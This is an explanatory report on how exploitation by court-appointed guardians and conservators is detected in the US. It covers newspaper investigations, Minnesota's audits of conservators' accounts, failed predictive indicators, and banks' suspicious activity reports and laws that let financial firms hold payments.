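Paul Kormanik, a lawyer in Columbus, Ohio, was guardian to more than 400 people. Working full time 250 days a year, he could have given each of them about five hours a year. One client's daughter said he had never met her mother. Anyone who knew the size of his caseload could have suspected neglect without visiting a client, but Ohio courts did not necessarily know it. According to the National Center for State Courts, a court in one county might not know that courts elsewhere had appointed the same person. In 2015 the Ohio Supreme Court began requiring courts to keep a roster of guardians with ten or more cases.

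The National Center credits the Columbus Dispatch with uncovering both the caseload and Kormanik's conduct. The newspaper's five-part series, "Unguarded", raised questions about his billing. The probate court then held hearings and found that he had misused a public fund that pays lawyers to handle legal matters for poor clients. By July 2014 it had barred him from taking new cases, the Dispatch's *Court* (2014) reported. According to the Dispatch, at least two families began to suspect him of taking cash or belongings only after reading the series. In those cases the newspaper alerted the relatives, when it is usually the other way around.

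State agents had begun investigating the thefts in May 2013, about a year before the series, because of an anonymous tip (Ohio Attorney General, *Attorney General DeWine, Franklin County Prosecutor O'Brien Announce Indictment of Guardian*, 2014). Concerns about Kormanik had reached the Ohio Supreme Court as early as 2007, according to the National Center for State Courts. So the newspaper did not discover the thefts, though it may well have sped up the case. The indictment covered transfers between March 2012 and January 2014, so the last of them took place eight months after the state began investigating.

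Kormanik pleaded guilty in 2015 to taking more than $40,000 from the accounts of four clients after their deaths. He died before sentencing. An Ohio fund for victims of dishonest lawyers later approved $201,910 for 35 of his clients, according to Court News Ohio's *Columbus Attorney's Victims to Be Reimbursed More than $200,000*. The guilty plea therefore left out most of the victims and about four-fifths of the money.

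### Palm Beach: the judge's wife

Elizabeth Savitt became a professional guardian in Palm Beach County, Florida, in 2011. Her husband, Martin Colin, was a judge in the division that appoints guardians there. Her cases went to his colleagues instead of him, and most went to a friend of his. The Palm Beach Post's *Guardianships A Broken Trust* (2016) drew on several kinds of evidence that no single judge had put together.

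Savitt had about 25 appointments, nearly all of them guardianships. In any one file, a relative's objection to her fees looked like another family quarrel. When the reporters compared the files, they found that families with no connection to one another had complained that Savitt paid herself before a judge approved the payment. The auditor at the county clerk's office, who had reviewed about 800 guardianship cases, told the reporters she was the only guardian he had seen do this.

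The reporters also searched property records. Savitt had stopped paying a loan on a house, and six days before it was due to be auctioned, she paid $308,000. One client's son wanted to know whether his father's money had paid for it. Prosecutors later subpoenaed records, and both they and the clerk's inspector general concluded that no client's money had gone into the house. Public records can show that a payment is odd, but tracing the source of the money usually requires bank records.

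The reporters also looked at the judge's other cases and found that he had presided for years over cases involving his wife's lawyers. After they started asking about this, he withdrew from 115 such cases in six months, before the investigation appeared.

Officials already knew about much of this. The Palm Beach Post (2018) reported that a call to the clerk's fraud hotline prompted an investigation in 2012, and more tips prompted another in 2014. In May 2012 the clerk's office warned the chief judge about the conflict of interest. The chief judge told Colin to stay out of his wife's cases, and Savitt kept working as a guardian. State law kept the clerk's findings confidential. Relatives objected in court and lost. When one client's former lawyers said that $400,000 was missing from her accounts, a judge ruled that they had no standing to pursue it, according to a Post article republished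 by the advocacy group NASGA (2019).

The reporting was therefore mostly amplification, but it led to changes that four years of confidential warnings had not. The chief judge standardised billing and required judges who worked alongside Colin to withdraw from Savitt's cases, according to the ABA Journal's *Chief judge changes policies after news of guardianship work by judge's wife*. Colin's friend still gave Savitt another case in January 2017. The state revoked her registration only in March 2019, after finding that she had improperly taken money in advance and had not fully disclosed her marriage to a judge, according to the Florida Department of Elder Affairs' *Historic Revocation is Permanent and Prohibits the Guardian from Practicing* (2019). Prosecutors had found no evidence of a crime. Savitt called the families' complaints baseless and correctly pointed out that judges had always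 approved her fees, but those approvals were much of what the families were complaining about.

### Ventura County and New York

In March 2026, CalMatters' *She directed $2.7 million from her elderly clients to her husband's company* described a similar conflict of interest in California. Angelique Friend, a professional conservator in Ventura County, often hired her husband, David Esquibias, as her lawyer. She also hired his company, Townsgate In-Home Services, to look after her clients. CalMatters reviewed her publicly available cases, found six in which she had used Townsgate, and added up the payments in her accountings, which totaled $2.7 million. One woman had $1.1 million when Friend became her conservator and paid the company $873,000 in about three years.

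The reporters then compared what the couple had told the court with records held elsewhere. Friend and Esquibias swore in one case that Friend was not an agent, officer, employee or consultant of Townsgate. But in the company's state licensing file, she had signed a pledge to be present throughout its opening hours as its representative. An inspector who visited in 2020 recorded meeting an "Angelique Love", and Friend's marriage licence gives Love as her maiden name. The reporters also learned from property records that a lawyer whose firm represented at least two of the Townsgate clients had lent Friend $1 million through his family trust.

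CalMatters seems to have discovered these discrepancies itself, but the court already knew about the conflict of interest, which Friend had often disclosed. The judge, Roger Lund, had criticised her in at least three cases for hiring Townsgate without permission, but then approved the payments. Families had complained to him and to the state's Professional Fiduciaries Bureau. Friend says she followed the law, which allows such arrangements if the court approves them as in the client's interest. One client's son was glad his mother had been able to spend her last days at home, although he had not known who owned the company.

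Weeks after CalMatters sent the court questions, the presiding judge moved Lund to family court. His replacement ruled that Friend had violated court rules in three cases, ordered her to stop hiring her husband and his company, and blocked his legal fees in those cases, CalMatters reported. The new judge needed little new evidence, because the objection stated in the Ventura County Superior Court's *Probate Notes* (2026) is only that a conservator who pays her spouse from a client's estate could appear to have a conflict of interest.

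California had created the bureau because of the Los Angeles Times series. The bureau has reported no action against Friend over Townsgate. CalMatters found that the bureau began receiving complaints about another fiduciary within months of licensing her in 2011 and kept receiving them for years. The reform gave families another place to complain, but it did not ensure that anyone would act.

ProPublica's *The Unbefriended* (2024), a continuing series, examines guardianship in New York, where more than 28,000 adults are under guardianship. Many are poor and have no family able to help. Examiners' caseloads are part of the problem. In New York City, 157 examiners review guardians' reports on 17,411 people, or about 111 each, and a review can take years, ProPublica found. One guardian used a client's money to hire a home care company that she owned, at $80,000 to $100,000 a year. A lawyer,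 another guardian and a judge had raised concerns, but other judges overrode them, according to ProPublica.

The series led the state attorney general to open an investigation and the courts to appoint a special counsel. ProPublica reported that a governor's task force was still calling for more money and oversight in August 2025. Reporters may be especially useful to people without relatives, who often have no one to complain for them. These people are also harder for reporters to find, since no one calls a newspaper about them.

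### What reporters cannot read

All these methods depend on court files being open to the public. The Seattle Times found that judges and court commissioners in Washington State had sealed the entire file in at least 398 guardianship cases since 1990, many of them improperly. The paper also reported that a guardian in Spokane got the court to seal a file containing a son's complaints about her, so the next family thinking of hiring her could not read them. According to the National Center for State Courts, about half the states restrict access to parts of the record, often including the accountings.

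Sealing also distorts the counts. Newsday describes a review of guardianship files in 14 New York counties that found no accounting in 22% of the files in Nassau County and 29% in Suffolk County. The researchers could read only unsealed files, so the true percentages are higher if guardians with something to hide are more likely to ask for their files to be sealed.

Judges have reason to worry that opening guardianship records could lead to identity theft. When a Florida official proposed opening more of them, a probate judge predicted this and called the idea "absurd," according to the Business Observer. But courts can black out account and Social Security numbers and leave payments visible, such as what a conservator paid her husband.

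Money and staff also limit these investigations. The Associated Press needed reporters in every state, and few local newspapers now have enough people to spend months in a courthouse. ProPublica and CalMatters, both non-profits, cover areas much larger than a county. A small court could easily go decades without a reporter reading its files.

Newspapers also tend to catch guardians who are unrelated to their victims. Most of the conservators in the National Center's press search were unrelated, compared with only about a quarter of guardians in the Associated Press's random sample. The two samples are nearly 30 years apart, but the difference is too large to ignore. Even without any preference among editors, the method favours cases with many victims, because a pattern is easier to find across a professional's 25 client files than in the single file left by a daughter who robs her mother.

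### "A few bad apples"

In 1987 some judges told the Associated Press that abuse was rare and that the system ran well apart from a few bad apples. A lawyer for Pennsylvania's legislature said it worked remarkably well "even with the scoundrels". *Crisis in Conservatorships*, an article by California probate lawyers, describes the Los Angeles Times series as "purportedly" about professional conservators and argues that the law had continually adapted to new problems since 1990. The head of a New York guardianship company called ProPublica's reporting misguided and incomplete but did not respond when Pearson, the reporter, asked him for specifics. A lawyer who has represented Friend said that many relatives who complain are thinking of their inheritance.

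Some of this is fair, because exposés are about the worst guardians that reporters can find, and even the Associated Press wrote that most guardians were dedicated and caring. The best support for the judges' view comes from the Palm Beach auditor. The Palm Beach Post reported that by 2018 he had examined 2,000 guardianship cases and found only one guardian, Savitt, taking fees in advance. That practice, at least, seems to be rare. But the auditor had checked the accounts, and most of the judges who called abuse rare in 1987 had no comparable evidence. A probate commissioner in Phoenix, who received information on 60 guardianships a day, told the Associated Press that he audited 12 cases a year.

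## What professional auditors find in guardians' accounts

Minnesota's courts have employed trained auditors since 2012 to compare conservators' accounts with bank statements. The auditors have raised a serious concern about the money in roughly one audit in ten, which suggests that official checks can find exploitation. Few other courts do anything similar, although most say they monitor conservators.

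### Review, examination and audit

The National Center for State Courts distinguishes three ways courts check a conservator's accounting. In a review, the court checks whether the conservator filed it on time. In an examination, someone quickly checks whether it seems complete, accurate and reasonable. In an audit, a trained auditor or accountant compares it with bank statements, invoices and other outside records, and may also ask whether the spending benefited the person under guardianship.

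Courts routinely check conservators' accounts through reviews and examinations, but neither is likely to expose a careful thief. A review catches conservators who file nothing, and a thief has good reason to file on time. An examination can catch arithmetic errors or a strange purchase that the conservator has listed. But a conservator who has taken $10,000 can enter it as home repairs, and the accounting will still balance. Someone would have to check an invoice, a bank statement or the house itself to discover that the repairs were never made.

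State law seldom requires courts to do more than confirm that the paperwork arrived. According to the Center, more than 20 states require some form of court review by statute, but the statutes do not specify which of the three activities they require. Some courts mark a case "closed" once they appoint the conservator, and may then lose track of the accountings.

Minnesota used to be much the same. In *Written Testimony to the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (2016), Boyko recalls that staff in some counties verified receipts, while staff in others ran adding-machine tapes to check the totals. Boyko had managed the state's new audit programme since it began in 2012.

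### How the Minnesota programme works

The programme grew out of a scandal. Ramsey County, which includes St Paul, had refused to appoint one professional conservator because of serious concerns about her, but she continued to handle cases in other counties. Prosecutors eventually charged her with stealing $68,000 from ten people. In 2005 the county built an online accounting system for about $40,000, according to *Implementation Guide for Modernizing Conservatorship Monitoring* (Boyko, Holt and colleagues, 2019). The state courts made the system compulsory statewide in 2011 and replaced it in 2014 with better software called MyMNConservator.

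Every conservator in the state must use this software. Within 60 days of appointment, the conservator lists what the person owns. After that, the conservator enters every item of income, spending and debt, and files an accounting once a year. The software does the arithmetic, flags entries that match a list of warning signs, and queues the accounting for an audit or a lighter check.

In Minnesota, a central team audits conservators' accounts for all 87 counties. It originally audited the first annual accounting of every conservator who managed more than $3,000, then audited the larger accounts every four years. *New program will increase audit frequency for conservator-managed accounts* (Minnesota Judicial Branch, 2018) describes the expansion of these audits to every first accounting, regardless of the amount. The team still audits later accountings above $10,000 every four years. A second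 team checks the smaller accounts, and the larger ones in the years between audits. Judges and court staff can refer any account to the auditors at any time.

When an audit begins, the conservator has to hand over bank statements, cancelled cheques, receipts, invoices and tax returns. The auditor matches them with the accounting and considers whether the spending suits the person's circumstances. According to Boyko, this takes eight hours on average, but anything from one hour for a tidy account to more than 40 for a complicated one. The auditor then grades the account and sends a report to the judge and the conservator. Boyko gave the Senate the grades for January to October 2016:

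| Level | What the auditor found | Share of audits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No problems | 17% |
| 2 | Minor errors, such as expenses in the wrong category | 48% |
| 3 | Several errors, such as a wrong balance or missing income, but no concern about loss | 23% |
| 4 | Concern of loss, loans from the person's money, spending without court approval or against the person's interests, or funds mixed with the conservator's own | 12% |

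In 2017 the programme added a fifth level for conservators who do not produce their documents.

### What the auditors found

Some of the level 4 findings are hard to explain innocently. Boyko describes an elderly man in a nursing home whose accounts showed spending at nail salons and women's clothing stores. Another nursing home resident, who had no driving licence, had apparently bought a Ford pickup truck with expensive accessories. One conservator produced an invoice for a prepaid burial account that did not exist. An examination might have revealed the truck purchase if the conservator had listed it honestly, but it probably would not have revealed that the burial account was fake.

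In 2016 the Star Tribune, a Minneapolis newspaper, read the court records of more than 100 level 4 cases. In one, the parents of a young man with cerebral palsy had used his money to buy a truck for the family's alpaca ranch, saying he enjoyed being with the animals. A judge ordered them to repay $21,991. In another case, auditors noticed that spending from the account of Howard Hakkila, who had a brain injury, had risen 58% in a year and included charges at a beachwear shop. The court replaced his daughter as conservator and ordered her to repay $24,746. She was later sentenced to probation for financial exploitation.

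The share of audits that reach level 4 varies by source. The Minnesota Judicial Branch's *Minnesota's Conservator Auditing Program Earns National Award Recognition* (2015) puts it at nearly 14%, and Boyko's figure for most of 2016 is 12%. But Boyko and colleagues found only about 8% in two research datasets. One contained 1,302 audits from the first 17 months of the new software, and the other contained 680 audits from November 2016 to October 2017. The sources do not explain the difference. The 14% may include the programme's first two years, when auditors were reviewing conservators whom nobody had properly checked before.

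These percentages show how often a serious concern appears when officials check accounts on a schedule instead of waiting for a complaint. They are not a share of discoveries or a detection rate, because nobody knows how much exploitation the auditors missed. The totals also include accounts that judges or court staff referred because they were already suspicious, which probably raises the percentages. Even so, 8% is far more than one would expect if auditing were useless.

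The programme may also prevent losses that never appear in its figures. Boyko told the newspaper that some conservators pay money back soon after they receive notice of an audit. A judge in Washington County, Minnesota, said he was seeing far fewer problems than he used to. That could be deterrence, or just better bookkeeping now that conservators have software to help them.

But auditors don't seem to have been the first to discover the state's best-known theft of the period. Federal veterans' officials and Stephan Grisham's own colleagues exposed his stealing, which began in about 2012, the year the programme started. Boyko cites what is evidently the same case as an example of her auditors working with federal investigators. A team of three that was still writing its procedures could easily have missed it, so the case is weak evidence of what the programme can find now.

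### When a concern becomes exploitation

A level 4 grade is an auditor's opinion, and a judge has to decide what to do about it. *Conservator Exploitation in Minnesota* (Uekert, Pogach and colleagues, 2018), a brief for the National Center for State Courts, reports what happened in 139 level 4 cases that were audited between June 2012 and November 2015 and decided by 61 judges.

A case counted as exploitation if prosecutors charged the conservator, a judge found that money had been lost, a judge ordered repayment, or the conservator repaid money with or without a hearing. By this test, 31 of the 139 cases (22%) were exploitation.

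Some of the other 108 cases may also have involved exploitation. In 22 of them, the person under guardianship died before or shortly after the hearing, and the court closed the case without a finding of loss. In another 11, the person was still alive but the court never scheduled a hearing. So in 33 cases, nearly a quarter of the total, an auditor had reported a serious concern and the court never settled whether money was missing. Excluding those 33 raises the share that counts as exploitation to 29%.

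How common exploitation appears depends heavily on how it is defined. Only one professional conservator in the 139 cases was convicted under the state's financial exploitation law, so counting only such convictions would make exploitation look very rare. The researchers rejected that approach because prosecutors are reluctant to charge conservators, many of whom are relatives. But their own test can also miscount, because it includes a son who misunderstood the rules and repaid the money and leaves out a thief whose mother died the week before the hearing.

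If 8% to 14% of audits reach level 4, and 22% of those cases pass the researchers' test, then roughly 2% to 3% of audited accounts contain exploitation that led to a charge, a finding of loss or repayment. The true figure could be much higher, because many cases ended without a decision, or lower if suspicious referrals make up a large part of the audits. Jamie Anderson, the judge who handled conservatorships in Hennepin County, told the Star Tribune that most problems come from misunderstandings. The 88% of accounts at levels 1 to 3 in 2016 suggest that she was right about conservators in general.

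These 31 cases differ from those in the newspapers. Most of the exploiters were relatives, most often the victims' children and then their siblings. An auditor working through a queue also reaches these family cases, which reporters tend to miss. One professional conservator accounted for four cases. Women made up about half of the 139 people but 22 of the 31 victims. Half of the victims were under 65, so a search limited to elder abuse would have missed many of them.

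Boyko and colleagues write that judges at first neither used nor valued the audit reports, though this improved with time. Many judges also felt unsure what they were allowed to do about a report that showed problems. Outside Hennepin and Ramsey counties, judges were generalists who might rarely see a conservatorship. The most common responses to confirmed exploitation were to remove the conservator and order repayment.

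### Trying to predict which accounts are bad

Audits are expensive, so several courts have made lists of red flags to help them choose which accounts to audit. Courts in Maricopa County, Arizona, and in Idaho used such lists to decide how closely to watch each case. The National Center for State Courts points out that most of these flags, such as unpaid bills, cash withdrawals and large purchases, came from anecdotes and indicate poor bookkeeping more than theft. Minnesota's software started with flags based on expert opinion, but auditors there found them so unhelpful that they stopped consulting them.

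Boyko and colleagues describe how researchers at the Center tried to do better by using statistics to predict which of the 1,302 audits from the first 17 months of MyMNConservator had reached level 4. They began with more than 60 variables and cut these to 12 by removing those that overlapped or predicted nothing. They then trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on half of the audits and tested it on the other half. It picked out 42 of the 53 level 4 audits, or 79%.

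Next they used a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, to produce ten simple indicators that the software could calculate. These included transactions in round numbers, the number of bank accounts, the conservator's fees, and spending on vehicles, clothing, groceries and restaurants. Some counted only in certain situations, such as when the person lived in a care facility. In 2016 Boyko told the Senate that the indicators could predict a level 4 audit.

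A year later the researchers tested the indicators on the 680 new audits, and the indicators failed. Accounts with more errors did tend to have more indicators, but the average number was highest at level 3, among conservators whose accounts were confused but raised no concern of loss. The researchers advised against programming the indicators into Minnesota's software or anyone else's.

The researchers give several reasons. Conservators enter the data themselves, and one may record Social Security income every month while another records it once a year. Many records lacked the person's age, and the first data set came from when everyone was still learning the software. The reported result probably also looked better than it was, because the researchers had tried 12 versions of the neural network and reported the one that did best on the test data.

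Rare events are hard to predict. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 accounts should be graded level 4, and a flag marks 79% of them and 20% of the rest. It would mark 63 level 4 accounts and 184 others, so about three-quarters of the marked accounts would be false alarms. The flag would still help a court with few auditors, because a marked account would be about three times as likely to be level 4 as an account chosen at random. But if the court audited only marked accounts, it would miss 17 of the 80.

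Like routine court review, all these indicators have the weakness of relying on what the conservator chose to enter. Boyko and colleagues suggest comparing each account with its own previous years instead of with other people's accounts, and the jump in Howard Hakkila's spending shows why that might work. The Center has also begun testing a system that monitors conservators' accounts through a financial company and alerts the court to anything unusual. This system would at least read transactions that the conservator did not type in. Until something like it has been shown to work, scheduled audits are the safer choice, because a conservator who steals cannot avoid them by keeping tidy accounts.

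### Why so few courts audit

The Center tried to spread Minnesota's system to New Mexico, Iowa, Indiana, Texas and Clark County, Nevada. When Boyko and colleagues reported in 2019, none of the five had it running. Iowa's court computers used Linux, but Minnesota's code was written for Microsoft systems. Texas looked at the code and decided to write its own. Indiana was adapting it for a trial in three counties, but planned to have judges check accounts wherever there were no auditors, who are the most important part of Minnesota's system.

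The pilots also found that many courts did not know which cases were open. Judges in New Mexico tracked overdue reports with spreadsheets, index cards or handwritten lists, and the state's courts had to go through more than 24,000 closed files to find out whether the people in them were still alive. In Texas, state reviewers found that 41% of the cases they read lacked required reports. By October 2020 they had also found 4,548 people who had died without the court's knowledge, according to the National Center for State Courts' *The need for court reform*. In thousands of cases, these courts had no accountings to check for theft.

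New Mexico's courts have since arranged for the State Auditor, who works outside the court system, to audit conservators' reports, and the legislature paid for three full-time staff. Texas set up a programme in 2019 that includes audits. Oregon also has auditors, but the Oregon Judicial Department's *Conservatorship Audit Program* describes audits of complex cases at a judge's request. This helps when a judge is already suspicious, but not when an account looks fine.

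A lack of money is the usual explanation for limited monitoring. In a 2020 survey by the National Center for State Courts, only 20% of judges, and 11% of all respondents, said they had enough resources to monitor guardianships. Even in Minnesota, auditors in 2015 could finish about 100 audits a month while 135 new ones arrived.

Still, auditing every account would cost little compared with the assets involved. Minnesota's conservators filed 5,575 accounts in 2015, covering $909 million. At eight hours each, auditing them all would take about 45,000 hours, the work of roughly 25 full-time auditors. If each auditor cost $100,000 a year, the total would be less than 0.3% of the assets. In 2016 the state's audit programme had seven full-time auditors and three part-time ones.

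Whether official review fails depends on what the officials read. A court that looks only at the conservator's own paperwork will miss most competent thieves, however diligent its clerks are. Comparing the paperwork with bank records uncovers a good deal of theft, but most courts don't do this because nobody has funded it. Nebraska's state auditors found a dishonest conservator by chance while checking a benefits programme, which is further evidence that outside auditors can notice what a court has overlooked.

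### Palm Beach's audits and hotline

In Palm Beach County, Florida, the county clerk's office has a guardianship fraud unit that performs what the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) calls enhanced audits and reports its findings to the judges. The clerk also runs a hotline, separate from the court, that accepts anonymous allegations about guardians, according to a later NCSC brief. Anonymity matters to a nurse or bookkeeper who could lose a job, or to a relative who fears losing visits. Some places make complaining much harder, such as Wyoming, which requires a "verified writing".

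A tip shows auditors where to look, and an audit can confirm an accusation that a judge might otherwise dismiss. But the Center gives no count of what the unit has found, and it notes that almost nobody has studied whether guardianship complaint procedures are easy to use or fair.

It still took years to stop Elizabeth Savitt, the guardian married to a judge, after the clerk's office first warned about her. As in the 11 Minnesota cases without a hearing, the officials who did the checking had found something, but the people with power to act did too little about it. Researchers who counted only cases that ended in a sanction would blame the auditors for this failure to act.

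### What an audit of accounts misses

Even a good audit covers only the money that the conservator controls. Patricia Heinrich's five children fought over her estate, which was worth over a million dollars. The Star Tribune reports that the court's auditors found only minor issues in her accounts. A forensic audit ordered by a judge then raised serious questions about a property transfer and $453,350 in gifts to family members, which one daughter had helped her make between 2011 and 2013. The daughter says her records would clear her. Because the daughter was not the conservator, auditors reviewing the conservator's accounting would ordinarily have had little reason to examine what she had done.

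The larger gap is in the oversight of non-financial decisions. In Minnesota, "guardian" means only someone who makes personal decisions, such as where a person lives and what medical care they get. The state's courts estimated in 2024 that 30,400 adults had private guardians, over five times the number of people with conservators in 2016. Minnesota has no audit programme for guardians, and the Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Guardianship of Adults* (2025) calls the oversight of them inadequate.

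A guardian files an annual report on the person's well-being. Court staff check that it is complete and look for certain "areas of concern", such as contact less than once a month, no medical care in the past year, or homelessness. They pass any report that shows one to a judge, but they do not assess whether the person's needs are being met. This is an examination in the National Center's sense, because the guardian writes the report and court staff have nothing like a bank statement to check it against. A former guardian and conservator told the evaluators "how easily I could manipulate my reporting, if I was so inclined".

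Honest reports may not lead to action either. One member of the courts' staff had seen guardians go months without speaking to the person in their care. The judge said no action should be taken, because state law sets no minimum for contact. The courts could say to within a million dollars how much money their conservators managed, but they could not give the evaluators a reliable list of guardians or of the people under guardianship. When reporting rules changed, the courts had the wrong addresses for hundreds of guardians.

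An audit might occasionally find signs of neglect, such as an unpaid nursing home bill or a year without any spending on clothes. It will not show that someone has bedsores or is afraid of the person who feeds them. Finding that out takes a visit or other records, such as medical claims. For now, Minnesota's courts mostly wait for someone to report such problems, and one judge told the evaluators that this leaves adults who have no family or friends, or who cannot speak, "very vulnerable".

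## Bank reports and calls to adult protective services

A conservator typically accounts to the court once a year, but the bank records each withdrawal on the day it happens, and the conservator can't edit the bank's records. American banks and other financial companies now file more than 150,000 reports a year about suspected exploitation of older people. Few of these reports seem to concern guardians, though, and courts would not normally learn that a bank had reported a guardian they supervise.

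### What a bank sees and what it files

The Oveross case in California shows why banks might be good at detecting abuse by conservators. The conservator allegedly hid 19 cheques from the court, but any bank that paid them had a record of them.

Bank staff sometimes see the victim as well. FinCEN's *Elder Financial Exploitation*, a 2024 analysis by the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports, describes staff who noted a customer's physical appearance, or nervousness in front of the person who had brought them in. But thieves increasingly avoid staff by using cash machines, online transfers and payment apps. A bank also can't easily tell what money was for. A $3,000 withdrawal might pay a roofer or a casino, and if the person has accounts at three banks, each sees only part of the spending.

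According to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Suspicious Activity Reports on Elder Financial Exploitation* (2019), a bank must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN if it suspects that transactions totalling at least $5,000 involve a crime. For businesses that cash cheques or transfer money, the threshold is $2,000. Banks may report smaller sums but don't have to, so a guardian who skims $300 a month could stay below the threshold for 16 months.

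The form asks for the dates and the amount, and since 2013 it has had a box to tick for elder financial exploitation. The bank also writes a narrative of what happened. The CFPB's staff had to read these narratives to work out who the suspects were and whether anyone had actually lost money.

In general, only law enforcement and financial regulators can read a suspicious activity report, and even its existence is confidential. Many police forces have no direct access to the database and must ask a state or regional contact. Nobody notifies them when a bank files a report, so a report about a guardian may sit unread until an investigator happens to search for that guardian's name.

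### Calling for help or delaying a payment

A suspicious activity report doesn't stop a payment or send anyone to check on the customer. For that, the bank has to call adult protective services or the police, or hold the money back.

Some states require bank employees to call adult protective services about suspected exploitation, while others only permit it. The federal Senior Safe Act of 2018 protects financial institutions and their trained staff from lawsuits if they report suspected exploitation of someone aged 65 or over to protective services, the police or a financial regulator, in good faith and with reasonable care. It does not require them to report. The Act removes one reason for staying silent, but only about older customers, and half of the people exploited in Minnesota's audited cases were under 65.

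The power to delay a payment comes largely from state law. In 2016 an association of state securities regulators approved a model law for states to copy. *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022) reports that 30 states had adopted similar provisions by the end of 2020. These laws let brokers and investment advisers discuss their suspicions with a "trusted contact" the customer has named in advance, and hold a suspicious payment for 15 to 25 days. The authorities can allow a further 10 days. A firm that holds a payment must investigate and send its findings to the state securities regulator and adult protective services.

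FINRA, which oversees brokers, has similar national rules. Rininger (2023) describes a hold of up to 15 days, which a regulator or court can extend, and a duty to let older customers name a trusted contact.

Most of the state laws do not cover ordinary bank tellers. Carlin and colleagues count five states, Delaware, Kentucky, Texas, Virginia and Washington, that expressly gave these powers to all types of financial professionals. The powers matter because financial firms already had to report suspicious payments to the Treasury, but by the time anyone investigated, the money was often hard to recover. The head of Alabama's securities division told the researchers that nine out of ten cases there are handled by reaching the trusted contact, and that a hold is the last resort.

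### What the reports count

The number of reports has risen quickly. The CFPB found that financial companies filed about 1,300 a month on elder exploitation in 2013 and 5,300 a month in 2017. FinCEN was receiving almost 16,000 a month between June 2023 and January 2024. The two analyses compare as follows:

| | CFPB | FinCEN |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the totals | 2017 | June 2022 to June 2023 |
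| Reports filed | 63,500 | 155,415 |
| Suspicious sums, including failed attempts | $1.7 billion | $27 billion |
| Suspect was a stranger | 51% | About 80% |
| Suspect was a fiduciary | 7% | Not given |
| Guardians counted separately | No | No |
| Filer noted a report to adult protective services | 23% | Not given |

The CFPB's percentages come from a random sample of 1,051 reports filed between April 2013 and September 2017. Its dollar total is not comparable with FinCEN's. The CFPB left out the largest 1% of reports, many of them about things like fake cheques for millions of dollars. Including those reports would have added $16.1 billion in 2017 alone. FinCEN's total may include duplicates and typing errors. Most of the apparent sixteenfold increase could therefore come from how the two agencies added up the money.

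The evidence on guardians is very thin. The CFPB's 7% amounts to about 74 reports, and its "fiduciary" category combines guardians with trustees, people who manage government benefits, and agents whom someone has authorised to act for them under a power of attorney. The CFPB does not say how many of the 74 reports involved guardians. FinCEN found that adult children were the suspects in nearly 40% of thefts by people the victim knew. Professional caregivers came next, followed by much smaller numbers of neighbours and financial advisers. FinCEN does not list guardians, although some of the adult children may also have been guardians.

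The CFPB's figures suggest that dishonest fiduciaries are worth catching. Older people lost an average of $83,600 when the suspect was a fiduciary and $17,000 when it was a stranger. The thefts may also go on longer. Suspicious activity lasted 120 days on average, but 158 days when the victim was under guardianship or seemed to have diminished capacity. The CFPB combined those two groups, so the longer duration can't be attributed to guardianship alone.

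Companies noted in only 28% of the sampled reports that they had also told a local, state or federal authority. They told adult protective services in 23% of cases and law enforcement in 7%. Banks and credit unions noted telling an authority in slightly more than half of their reports, but money-transfer and cheque-cashing businesses did so in 1%. These are minimum figures, because a branch manager could have called protective services without anyone noting it on the form.

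### How much do banks miss?

The CFPB also roughly estimated how much exploitation the reports capture. Surveys suggest that at least 3.5 million older Americans were exploited in 2017, so 63,500 reports would cover less than 2% of cases. This is about as close as the banking data come to a detection rate, but the survey the CFPB used measured exploitation by relatives and caregivers, while about half the reports concerned strangers. If only the other half is counted, the reports cover less than 1% of cases. Many reports are also unconfirmed, and several can concern the same person.

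FinCEN offers several possible explanations for the small number of reports about relatives and caregivers. Such thefts may be rarer than scams, banks may be worse at detecting them, or the sums may fall below the reporting threshold. A bank has reason to notice when an 80-year-old suddenly wires $40,000 abroad, but it will have much more trouble spotting a daughter who has always done her mother's shopping and now also buys her own groceries with her mother's card.

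The banks' share of discoveries also depends partly on how much a few companies spend on looking for abuse. In FinCEN's data, 4,472 institutions filed at least one report, but two banks filed 33% of the total. Those two may be very large, but better software or a more cautious legal department could also explain why they filed so many.

A bank may also report abuse that someone else noticed first. The CFPB describes a typical case in which a woman tells her mother's bank that her brother, who has power of attorney, is stealing from their mother. The bank checks the account, finds spending at liquor stores and casinos, and calls adult protective services. A researcher who counted only the call would credit the bank with detecting abuse that the daughter had reported to it.

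More recent national figures come from victims instead of banks. The FBI received more than 201,000 complaints in 2025, with losses of $7.7 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Can Advisors Do More to Combat Elder Financial Abuse?* Those figures depend on people reporting crimes themselves, which many people under guardianship cannot do.

### Did the state laws reduce exploitation?

The study by Carlin and colleagues provides the best evidence that enlisting financial companies can help. States adopted the model law at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in states that had adopted it with changes over the same months in states that had not. For example, if reports rose from 10 to 13 a month in a county without the law and from 10 to 12 in a similar county with it, the estimated effect would be one fewer report per month, even though reports rose in both counties.

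The comparison works only if the states would have followed similar trends without the law. The researchers found that neither the number of earlier exploitation cases nor the size of the elderly population predicted whether or when a state adopted the law. They also checked whether the trends had diverged before adoption.

They estimate that the laws reduced monthly reports of elder exploitation by 3% of a standard deviation within a year and by 7% within two. A standard deviation measures how widely the counts vary, so these figures are not percentages of all abuse. An earlier draft by Carlin and colleagues put the reduction at 0.3 cases per county per month after two years, and 0.6 cases, or 15% of a standard deviation, after four. Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*, a summary from the university where two of the researchers work, overstates this finding as a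 15% cut in elder financial abuse. The first version of the study, Carlin, Umar and Yi's *Deputization* (2020), estimated a 4% to 6% fall in suspected cases.

Fewer reports may not mean less financial abuse. The CFPB took the growth in reports up to 2017 as a sign that companies had become more attentive, so a fall could mean that they had become less so. Advisers might also have called the trusted contact, learned that the payment was innocent, and filed nothing. The researchers therefore also examined crimes that local police had reported to the FBI. Financial crimes against older people fell there too, especially those involving larger sums. This makes a real reduction more likely, although both sets of figures might omit cases that an adviser settled quietly with the family.

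The effect was stronger where there were more advisers and brokers per person and where they served wealthier clients. Investment advisers seem to have been more effective than brokers. The effect was also stronger where older people were more isolated, which the researchers measured with data on Facebook friendships and the number of religious congregations per person. This last result is encouraging because relatives and neighbours are least likely to help isolated people.

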